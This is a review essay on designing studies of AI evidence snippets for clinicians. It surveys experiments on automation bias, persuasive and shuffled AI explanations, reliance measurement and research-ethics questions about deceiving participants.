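Physicians can improve their answers without any new information. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues asked 167 physicians who had just sat the Swiss internal medicine exam to diagnose eight difficult written cases. They wrote a diagnosis for each case as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy, then returned to it and wrote a final one. Their average accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.22 to 0.26.

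The researchers had randomly assigned the physicians to four versions of the second look.

| Task on returning to the case | First diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No instructions | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| List findings that support the first diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| List findings against it | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The final scores did not differ significantly between the groups, so the advantage of listing findings could be chance. The possible advantage is still a reason to choose the task in the extra-time arm carefully, because someone who reads a snippet and looks for related text in the record is doing more than rereading. A more demanding comparison would give annotators without snippets the same number of minutes to pick out the three most informative sentences themselves. If their estimates improved as much as those of annotators with snippets,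 the system would have saved some searching but not chosen better evidence.

Annotators in the extra-time arm should also have to reread every case. *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (2015) let 47 medical residents choose which of 16 diagnoses to reconsider, and concluded, as its subtitle says, that "taking a second look is not enough". If annotators can skip the rereading, those with snippets will spend longer on the case and the arms will no longer be comparable.

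What clinicians look at may matter more than how long they look overall. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, residents received a correct or incorrect suggested diagnosis while a camera tracked their eyes. Residents who rejected an incorrect suggestion and found the right diagnosis had looked longer at the findings relevant to that diagnosis. The extra attention may have led them to the answer, or they may have thought of the answer and then looked for support. If attention comes first, a snippet could help by directing a clinician to the right part of the record, which extra time or random sentences would not do.

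### Why random text is not neutral

Annotators who see random sentences may still change their first estimates, because clinicians respond to details that should not affect them. *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability* (Phang, Ravani and colleagues, 2015) found this with 55 residents in Calgary. The residents read four short referral letters and had 90 seconds to estimate the probability of a named disease in each. For two of the letters, half the residents saw a version with extra details that are typical of the disease but don't help to distinguish patients who have it from patients who don't.

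Obesity is one such detail. Most people with Cushing's syndrome, a rare hormonal disorder, are obese, but so are many people without it. Phang and colleagues cite a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for obesity, so it should lower the estimated probability of Cushing's, if it changes it at all.

The extra details multiplied the residents' estimated odds by 2.83 on average (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 6.15). An increase of that size would move a resident's estimate from 20% to about 41%. The estimates followed the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable a disease is by how closely the patient resembles a typical case.

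For the other two letters, the researchers varied a statement that residents had to rate before reading the case. One version put the share of young women with weight loss who have an overactive thyroid at over 95%, and another put it at under 0.000001%. Both figures are absurd, but residents who saw a statement favouring the disease gave estimated odds about twice as high (2.04, interval from 1.09 to 3.81). A false risk figure on an annotator's screen could have a similar effect.

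Phang and colleagues note that the time limit and the lack of reference material may have encouraged shortcuts. They also studied only one training programme and only two letters with extra details. But the intensive care annotators were also in a hurry, and their system searched for common complaints such as tiredness and back pain as signs of cancer. Snippets like these could persuade clinicians to raise their estimates by making a patient resemble a typical case, without helping them distinguish patients who have cancer from those who don't.

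Weak evidence can also reduce belief in the claim it supports. Brown University (2011) describes experiments by Fernbach and Sloman in which some people read a weak reason to believe a prediction, such as an endorsement for a candidate in a close race. Compared with people who read no reason, they acted as if the prediction were less likely to come true. An annotator who sees a weak snippet might likewise conclude that the system found nothing better.

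Estimates in the random-sentence arm may therefore rise or fall, so researchers should compare the change in the real-snippet arm with the change in this arm instead of with zero. The random sentences should match the real snippets in length, age and type of note, or annotators may recognise them. Some random sentences will contain useful evidence by chance. Removing them makes the arm a better sham control but less representative of random selection, so researchers need to decide in advance whether to do so. At the end, they can ask annotators whether they think the text was selected by a model or at random. If most annotators guess correctly, the arms differ in expectations as well as in content.

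### Deliberately faulty explanations for clinicians

Shuffling explanations keeps their appearance but removes their meaning. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, used this control with eight hospital clinicians, four of whom had one to three years' experience. The paper's model recommended insulin doses and showed how much each factor, such as a recent glucose reading or an earlier dose, had raised or lowered the recommendation.

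In the main experiment, clinicians chose doses for 40 cases without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with that dose and a genuine explanation. The stages were at least a week apart. A panel of three specialists had set the reference doses.

| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

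Error was significantly lower with both the dose and the explanation than without AI, but not significantly lower than with the dose alone. Junior clinicians accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. Senior clinicians' accuracy changed little, but they also became more confident.

For 10 cases, the researchers replaced the genuine explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling the factors and their contributions. A high glucose reading might, for example, appear as a reason to give less insulin. Experts checked that none of the faulty explanations described a rare but plausible situation. The clinicians did not know that the explanations were faulty. He et al. report that the benefit of the explanations weakened and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians.

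This is evidence that clinicians respond to the content of an explanation and not just to its presence. It is weaker evidence that the faulty explanations led them to choose worse doses, because the "benefit" score combines accuracy with confidence. A clinician who noticed that an explanation made no sense might sensibly keep the same dose but feel less sure of it. If lower confidence reduces the score, the explanation would then appear to have done harm. Reporting dose error and confidence separately for the 10 cases would show whether the doses themselves got worse.

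The design is also limited because all clinicians went through the stages in the same order and the study tested dosing, not diagnosis. The explanations concerned the model's reasoning, whereas a snippet presents a fact about the patient. A closer equivalent for snippets would keep the text accurate and shuffle the votes beside it, so that a sentence about clear lungs might appear with a high vote for pneumonia. Annotators would then discount the vote if they relied on the text, or raise their estimates if they relied on the vote.

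### Longer and more persuasive explanations

Two experiments from 2026 varied the wording or length of explanations. Neither tested clinicians or used medical cases, but both recorded how people responded when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

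The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but the extreme version had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put them off. In an exploratory analysis, the increase in following the AI was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones. People distinguished correct from wrong predictions fairly well without an explanation, but less well with one. About 30% of participants who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% to 24% of those who saw persuasive language, though that difference could be due to chance.

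*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) is closer in design to a snippet study because participants answered before and after seeing the AI's output. In this news study, 124 online workers classified short news extracts as left, centre or right. Each worker then saw a GPT-4o label with either a brief, one-sentence explanation or a detailed one with three points, and classified the extract again. Workers changed 19.9% of their answers after detailed explanations and 7.5% after brief ones.

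The reference answer was the usual political leaning of the publisher. Sorting the changes by that answer shows what the extra persuasion achieved.

| Change of answer | Brief explanation | Detailed explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the reference answer | 5 | 14 |
| Away from the reference answer | 5 | 14 |
| From one other answer to another | 4 | 9 |
| Total changed, out of 186 | 14 (7.5%) | 37 (19.9%) |

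Detailed explanations produced more than twice as many changes but no net gain in agreement with the reference. Workers' agreement with the reference rose from 68% to 76% when the AI's label matched it, and fell from 26% to 18% when the label did not. Their confidence rose by almost the same amount in both cases.

Wang and colleagues generated the brief and detailed outputs separately, and the two groups saw different labels for 8 of the 60 articles. Leaving those articles out made little difference to the result. A publisher's leaning is also only a rough guide to the leaning of a single extract, so some changes away from the reference may have been reasonable.

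Clinicians may be harder to mislead than online workers. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues on skin conditions, in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. But the paper also concludes from earlier research that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

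### Relying too much and relying in the wrong cases

In the news study, only 49% of the AI's answers matched the reference, so following it helped workers as often as it hurt them. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, workers who followed it just as readily would have improved their answers, even if they were no better at noticing its mistakes. Estimates can show good discrimination because the system is accurate, because annotators know when to trust it, or both.

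In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer a way to separate persuasion from accuracy. They define reliance as how often a person adopts the AI's answer when the two disagree. They then compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often the person and the AI are each right in each kind of case.

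Suppose a clinician and a system disagree about pneumonia in 100 cases. In 50 of them, the system shows a clear snippet, such as a test result, and is right 90% of the time. In the other 50, it shows a vague snippet and is right 30% of the time. Whenever the system is wrong, the clinician is right.

| Strategy | Correct with clear snippets | Correct with vague snippets | Total correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
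| Never follow the system | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Always follow the system | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Follow it only when the snippet is clear | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Follow it 70 times, in the best cases | 45 | 27 | 72 |
| The clinician: follow it in 40 clear and 30 vague cases | 37 | 23 | 60 |

The best fixed policy is always to follow the system, which gives 60 correct answers. An ideal decision-maker gets 80, so using the snippets well can add up to 20 correct answers. The clinician gets 60, the same as always following the system.

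Part of the loss comes from following the system too often, in 70 cases instead of 50. Even someone who chose the best 70 cases would get only 72 right. Guo and colleagues call this the reliance loss, and express it as a fraction of the possible gain:

reliance loss = (80 − 72) / 20 = 0.4

The rest comes from following the system in the wrong cases. The clinician rejected 10 clear snippets and accepted 30 vague ones:

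discrimination loss = (72 − 60) / 20 = 0.6

Telling this clinician to trust the system less could recover at most 8 correct answers. Recovering the other 12 requires the clinician to get better at judging which snippets deserve trust. Here, "discrimination" means telling good advice from bad, not the difference in shifts between patients with and without a diagnosis.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments, none of them medical. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those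 who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss, so answering first may reduce excessive trust without helping people recognise the AI's mistakes.

The remaining experiment, on fake hotel reviews, was a poor test of collaboration. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two sets of answers barely improved on the AI alone. A snippet study needs cases in which clinicians are sometimes right when the system is wrong, so that it can test whether they know when to disagree.

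This method also answers the objection about true evidence. In their ultrasound study, Nicolson and colleagues judged reliance by its outcome, so a clinician who trusts all 50 clear snippets makes 5 errors by their standard. Guo and colleagues count no errors in this case, because trusting a clear snippet was the best choice with the information available.

The method is harder to apply to snippets than to the example. It assumes that people choose one of two answers, but an annotator who starts at 20% and sees a predicted risk of 60% can settle on 35%. Every snippet is also different, and if researchers treat each one as a separate type of case, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows all the answers in advance and would get 100 right. Guo and colleagues suggest grouping similar cases and checking the groups on data held back from the analysis, which requires far more than the 58 sessions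 of the intensive care study. A smaller study can report persuasion and discrimination and leave this further split to a larger one.

### Deceiving clinicians and telling them afterwards

Some of the comparison arms require deceiving clinicians. Giving them extra time with the record doesn't. Showing them random sentences doesn't have to either, if the screen in every arm says "text from this patient's record" and doesn't claim that a model chose it. One-sided evidence is accurate but gives a misleading picture of the patient. Shuffled explanations and unsupported snippets are false, and the study works only if clinicians don't know which items are false.

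Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Marusich's group limited their own study to explanations that matched the AI's actual prediction, and they warn that research on adversarial explanations raises ethical issues.

When false snippets are shown to clinicians, the most serious risk is to patients, so researchers should use them only with old, anonymised records and never in a system that staff are using for care. A false explanation could also teach clinicians something wrong. For example, a junior doctor who has read several plausible but shuffled reasons for an insulin dose might remember one on the ward.

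To obtain consent without revealing the details, researchers can tell clinicians before the study that some of the text may be random, incomplete or wrong, and that they will learn which at the end. This warning will probably make clinicians more careful than they would be with their hospital's own software, so the study may understate how easily false text misleads them. Giving every arm the same warning at least keeps the comparison fair.

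Debriefing should identify each false or shuffled item and give the correct information beside it. Annotators who saw one-sided evidence should see what the system left out. They should also learn that the researchers designed the text to be convincing, and be able to withdraw their answers. If the annotators' colleagues are still taking part, researchers may need to wait until the last session to reveal which items were false, but they should keep the delay short. He and colleagues do not mention whether they told their eight clinicians about the faulty explanations afterwards.

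With eight participants from a few hospitals, a supervisor could identify a junior doctor from a chart of who accepted false explanations. Researchers should publish results for groups rather than individuals, and agree with the hospitals beforehand that they won't use the results to assess staff.

Researchers can also use errors the system has already made instead of inventing them, such as the intensive care system's five unsupported snippets, which include the mistaken "history of sepsis". Showing annotators real mistakes still requires consent and debriefing, but it tests them on errors they might meet in practice, whereas invented errors may be easier or harder to spot. To collect enough real mistakes, researchers would first need to check several hundred snippets against the notes.

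## How far judgements moved in larger experiments

In larger experiments, clinicians saw risk scores, suggested diagnoses, explanations and facts that software extracted from patient records. They changed many of their answers, usually toward the AI's, so their accuracy tended to rise when the AI was right and fall, sometimes steeply, when it was wrong. None of these experiments isolated the effect of text from a patient's notes, so their results apply only partly to evidence snippets.

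### A cancer risk score for family doctors

In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) asked 157 family doctors (GPs) in England to judge 20 short written cases of possible bowel cancer. For each case, the GPs estimated how many of 100 such patients would have bowel cancer, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to refer the patient urgently to a specialist. They then saw the case again, with their own estimate and a risk score from the QCancer algorithm, and answered the same questions. GPs had to retype an estimate even to keep it, so changing it took no extra effort.

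Pálfi and colleagues found that the GPs' first risk estimates in this experiment differed from the algorithm's by an average of 16.5 percentage points. After seeing the algorithm's score, GPs moved an average of 10.2 points toward it. The average weight of advice was 0.54, about twice what Harvey and Fischer had found in their cattle experiment.

Despite that average, GPs rarely settled near the midpoint between their first estimate and the algorithm's. When the two differed, GPs kept their first estimate in 29% of responses. In another 27%, they adopted the algorithm's figure or, occasionally, went past it. Only 12% of responses had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A study of snippets should therefore publish the whole distribution of shifts as well as the average.

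GPs moved away from the algorithm in only 9 of 3,140 responses. Random changes of mind would have gone in both directions, so ordinary inconsistency explains very little of the movement.

These GPs moved further the more they disagreed with the algorithm, although some psychologists have argued that people reject advice that is very far from their own view. In the curve that Pálfi and colleagues fitted, each extra point of disagreement added about 0.78 points of movement when the gap was small and about 0.58 when the gap was 50 points. Doctors may describe their behaviour differently. Pálfi and colleagues cite a study in which 15 GPs used a cancer risk algorithm with actors as patients. Experienced GPs said they ignored the algorithm when it conflicted with their judgement, but the study did not measure whether they did.

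GPs also gave a range that they were almost certain contained their estimate. The average width of this range fell from 18.5 to 16.0 points after they saw the score, so they became slightly more confident. GPs whose initial ranges were narrow changed their estimates less. Their confidence may explain this, but estimates near zero also tend to have narrow ranges, and they have less distance to move when the algorithm gives a low risk.

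### From estimates to referrals

Within the same experiment, the share of judgements that the algorithm changed varies widely with the measure used. GPs changed about 71% of the risk estimates that differed from the algorithm's. They changed their inclination to refer in 26% of all responses, and switched between likely and unlikely to refer in 3%.

Kostopoulou and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the direction of the 808 changes in inclination. The counts in their text add up to 446 changes toward referral and 362 away from it, while one of their tables shows 327 toward and 481 away. The table is probably right, because the number of "likely" and "highly likely" answers fell from 2,177 to 2,122. GPs had also overestimated the risk in 70% of responses, so the score usually gave them a reason to refer less.

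The GPs were more willing to act on a high score than a low one, though. The odds that a GP changed inclination were almost three times as high when the GP had underestimated the risk as when the GP had overestimated it. One GP wrote of low scores, "I often ignored it". This caution is reasonable in referral decisions, since missing a cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary appointment. But because a decision depends on how bad each kind of error would be, there is reason for a snippet study to collect a probability as well.

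The share of appropriate referral decisions rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. Kostopoulou and colleagues counted a decision as appropriate if the GP referred a patient with a QCancer score of 3% or more, or did not refer a patient with a lower score. The 3% threshold comes from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. They counted "uncertain" answers as inappropriate, and nearly two thirds of the gain came from responses that GPs marked "uncertain" before or after seeing the score.

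The patients were hypothetical, so there were no diagnoses to check the decisions against. QCancer supplied both the advice and the correct answers, so the experiment measured agreement with the algorithm, not accuracy. Following the algorithm would probably help real patients, because in an earlier validation study it estimated a higher risk for patients with cancer than for patients without it about 90% of the time. But the 5-point gain is not evidence that GPs could tell good advice from bad, because all the advice they received was correct by definition.

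Even so, the paper's counts imply that 18 of the 95 reversed decisions became inappropriate, while the other 77 became appropriate. This could happen if a GP first put the risk at 20%, saw a score of 4% and decided not to refer, although 4% is above the referral threshold. The researchers had not told GPs about the threshold, and only four of the 94 who left comments mentioned it. A snippet could likewise improve a clinician's estimate and still lead to a worse decision.

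The score also affected estimates that GPs gave before seeing it. Their first estimates differed from the algorithm's by an average of 17.3 points in the first session and 15.7 points in the second, at least a day later. Kostopoulou and colleagues see this as welcome learning. In a snippet study that displayed probabilities, the same effect would gradually stop first estimates from being independent of the model. Randomising the order of cases, as these researchers did, at least prevents the drift from affecting the same patients every time.

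The score gave GPs no new facts about the patient, so the weight of 0.54 is a better guide to the effect of showing a risk figure beside a snippet than to the effect of the snippet itself.

### A recommendation that may have contained evidence

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested written recommendations from GPT-4. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain and saw an image of the patient's heart tracing (ECG). They answered four multiple-choice questions about risk, urgency and treatment, and could revise each answer after consulting GPT-4. Everyone read the same prepared response for the first two questions and questioned GPT-4 themselves for the other two.

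The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see a white man or a Black woman reading the same script. Average scores rose by about 18 percentage points in both groups, from 47% to 65% with the male patient and from 63% to 80% with the female patient.

Many of the improvements came from the first question. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the reference answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% wanted to see the patient again in a week. Good advice could therefore raise most physicians' scores on this question, while bad advice could lower only the scores of the 12% who had started with the reference answer.

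The result also depended on the version of the model. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, about a year after preparing the original response, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead. Most physicians had already chosen that test, so this answer would have given them little reason to change their minds.

Physicians may also have learned something new about the patient from the recommendation. The version of GPT-4 in the study could not process images, so the researchers gave it a written summary of the ECG that included "T wave inversion/flattening". Some physicians seem to have missed this subtle sign in the image. If GPT-4's response included it, physicians received evidence along with the advice.

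Goh and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the improvement, because a standard heart risk score would put the patient in the "moderate" category with or without the sign. But physicians don't have to decide by that score, and one who noticed the sign only after reading about it could reasonably have sent the patient to hospital. Showing one group only the sentence about the ECG and another only the recommendation would separate the two effects.

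No group reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so the study can't show how much physicians would have improved anyway. The physicians also knew that the study was about the influence of an AI system, and a researcher watched them by video.

Giving physicians access to a model may have much less effect than showing them its answer and asking them to reconsider. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes another trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The cases and scoring differed from those in the chest pain study, so the contrast is only suggestive. But the trial by Everett and colleagues, which showed physicians the AI's critique directly, also found a clear improvement.

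### When the AI was wrong

Clinicians in the GP and chest pain experiments got mostly good advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave 27 radiologists some bad advice, in an experiment Sánchez also describes. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the rating beside each image came from a new AI product, but the researchers had supplied it. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

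| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* explains that the left-hand figures are for mammograms with correct AI advice, not for readings without AI. The difference of about 60 points among inexperienced readers therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. For example, if these readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without AI, correct suggestions would have added 20 points and wrong ones would have removed 40.

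*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, does include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for bulges in blood vessels with and without an AI's markings. When the AI's marking was a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readings, the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but inexperienced readers were also the most easily misled in the mammogram experiment. A snippet study that recruits only medical students could therefore exaggerate how easily senior clinicians are misled.

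An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag an abnormality. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors. A snippet system could have a similar effect if clinicians take an empty result to mean that the record contains nothing relevant.

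These studies involved marks and ratings on images, but written advice can also mislead physicians. Sánchez reports a trial in which 44 physicians could consult language-model advice on six written cases. The researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases for half the physicians. That half reasoned less accurately than the others, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI.

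Clinicians can change their judgements because they see new evidence or because they defer to the system. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing their ratings after seeing an AI's output. The reasons were fairly evenly divided between noticing a finding they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Such self-reports are unreliable, but distinguishing new evidence from deference is useful in snippet studies, because a clinician can check an overlooked finding against the source note.

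### Biased predictions with and without heat maps

Developers often hope that an explanation will help clinicians notice when a prediction is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was the cause.

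Each clinician judged two cases without AI, then saw six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

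| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from biased predictions by about 2 points, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2). For the model that responded to age, they highlighted bones instead of lungs, because bone density changes with age. This gave clinicians a reason to be suspicious, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

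Biased predictions harmed clinicians' judgements more than standard predictions helped them. At these averages, the gains and losses would cancel out if about one in five predictions came from the biased model, or about one in three if clinicians also saw heat maps. The confidence intervals are too wide to treat these proportions as safety limits, but the proportions show why a small average benefit can conceal a serious risk.

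The clinical question was similar to the one in the intensive care study, which also covered pneumonia and heart failure, but the explanation was very different. A clinician has to work out that highlighted bones mean the model is responding to age, whereas "the patient is 84" is immediately clear. Text might therefore make a poor reason easier to recognise, but it might also make it more convincing, because age is a risk factor for pneumonia. This experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

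### Step-by-step explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or more scans. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three forms of written advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

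| | No AI | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Gain in accuracy over no AI, in points (95% interval) | | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | | 75% | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy where GPT-4 did equally well in every format | 77.6% | 89.6% | 95.8% | 94.0% |

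Radiologists with step-by-step explanations did best, and their 12-point advantage over those without AI is unlikely to be due to chance. They also scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those who saw a list. It is less clear that the explanations caused these differences, because GPT-4 also gave more correct diagnoses when it worked step by step.

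GPT-4 got 80% of the 20 cases right when it answered step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, a difference of one case. One case can change radiologists' accuracy by at most 5 points, so it could explain much of the 7.2-point difference but probably not all of it. The step-by-step output was right in three more cases than the first diagnosis on the list. Three cases can change radiologists' accuracy by up to 15 points, so they could explain the entire 9.7-point difference.

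Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways, with conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists given step-by-step explanations still did better than those given the other formats. They also ran an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, step-by-step explanations had no significant effect, and radiologists given the list scored slightly higher, as the bottom row of the table shows.

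The percentages in that row and the group sizes fit an analysis of just eight cases. Radiologists with AI diagnosed about 90% or more of these cases correctly, so GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them. Restricting the analysis removes the difference in GPT-4's accuracy, but also most of the cases where a good explanation could have helped radiologists catch a mistake.

Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step explanations work by helping radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. The data only partly support this. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With step-by-step explanations, they matched GPT-4's wrong diagnosis in only 30% of cases, but radiologists who saw just a diagnosis did so about as rarely, in 25% to 31%. The results are therefore better evidence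 that the list encouraged errors than that the step-by-step reasoning prevented them.

Because the radiologists gave no diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's, some of these matches may be mistakes they would have made anyway. GPT-4 also erred on different cases in different formats, and some errors may have been more convincing than others.

The step-by-step output is more like a generated snippet than a heat map is, because it describes clinical findings in words. But it also includes an argument for a diagnosis, whereas a snippet such as "atrial fibrillation on a heart tracing" states only a finding, and the clinician has to work out what it implies. No group in this experiment saw GPT-4's description of the findings without its conclusion.

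### Answers taken from patient records

In *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, Parikh summarises a 2026 randomised trial he co-led on prescreening, in which research staff search cancer patients' long records to see who qualifies for a clinical trial. Staff who worked with AI were right about 76% of the eligibility criteria, compared with 71% for staff who worked alone.

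AI alone was less accurate than people alone, according to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, so the staff could not have improved by copying its answers. They must have accepted more of its correct answers than its wrong ones, or used its output to find information and judged it themselves. An interim analysis of 74 patients showed the same ranking. Clinical Trials Arena reports accuracies of 63.5% for AI alone, 76.7% for people alone and 78.7% for people with AI. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so the radiologists who had its help could have improved by agreeing with it more often.

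The effect of AI on accuracy varied widely between criteria. AI raised accuracy from 81% to 91% for biomarkers, the features of a tumour or blood sample that help doctors choose a treatment. It lowered accuracy for ECOG performance status, a score for how well a patient manages everyday activities. Parikh reports that staff did worse with AI where it was badly wrong. Where the AI was right but staff were sceptical, staff with AI did worse than the AI alone.

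Staff took about 37 minutes per record with or without AI. Parikh suggests that staff with AI spent less time finding information and more time checking the AI's answers, which may have protected them from relying on it too much. If so, the result may not apply to clinicians in a hurry. The intensive care annotators spent about 3 minutes on a patient's record, which would leave little time for checking.

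Of the larger experiments, this trial comes closest to testing evidence snippets, because staff had to find facts in real notes and could compare the AI's answers with the full record. But checking whether a patient has a particular biomarker usually means finding the right report, whereas clinicians have to infer the probability of pneumonia from several uncertain findings. Parikh also doesn't say whether staff saw the passage behind each AI answer. A repeat of the trial could measure how much the passage contributes by giving some staff the answer alone and others the answer with its source.

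### Comparing the results

The table sets these results beside those of the intensive care study by McInerney and colleagues.

| Study | What clinicians saw | Change in judgement | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McInerney and colleagues | Snippets with risk figures | 8 of 174 estimates changed, 7 of them upward | 2 of the 7 increases matched a later diagnosis |
| Kostopoulou and colleagues; Pálfi and colleagues | Risk score | Estimates moved 10.2 points toward the score; 3% of referral decisions reversed | Up 5 points, judged by the same score |
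| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4's recommendations | Net movement toward the reference answers | Up 18 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Ratings presented as an AI's | No first answers | 37 to 60 points lower with wrong suggestions than with correct ones |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Predictions, with or without heat maps | No first answers for the same patients | Up 3 to 4 points with the standard model, down 9 to 11 with the biased one |
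| Spitzer and colleagues | Diagnosis, list or step-by-step explanation | No first answers | 3 to 12 points higher than without AI |
| Parikh | Answers extracted from patient records | Compared groups with and without AI | 5 points higher with AI |

The intensive care, GP and chest pain studies were the only ones in which the same clinician judged the same patient before and after seeing the AI's output. The others compared groups of clinicians or sets of cases, which gives the net effect on accuracy but not how many judgements changed. A 12-point gain could mean that 12 in every 100 diagnoses went from wrong to right, or that 32 did so while 20 went from right to wrong.

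The estimated harm from wrong advice depends partly on the comparison. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, while Jabbour and colleagues compared biased predictions with no AI at all, which gives a smaller difference. Both groups also chose how often the AI would mislead clinicians. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and half of the AI predictions for patients with respiratory failure came from a biased model. To predict a real system's effect, researchers need separate results for right and wrong output, which they can weight by how often that system makes mistakes.

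The choice of cases also affects the size of the benefit. The chest pain study had the largest gain in the table, but it used a single patient and a triage question that 88% of physicians initially got wrong. If physicians had started at 90%, their scores could not have risen by 18 points.

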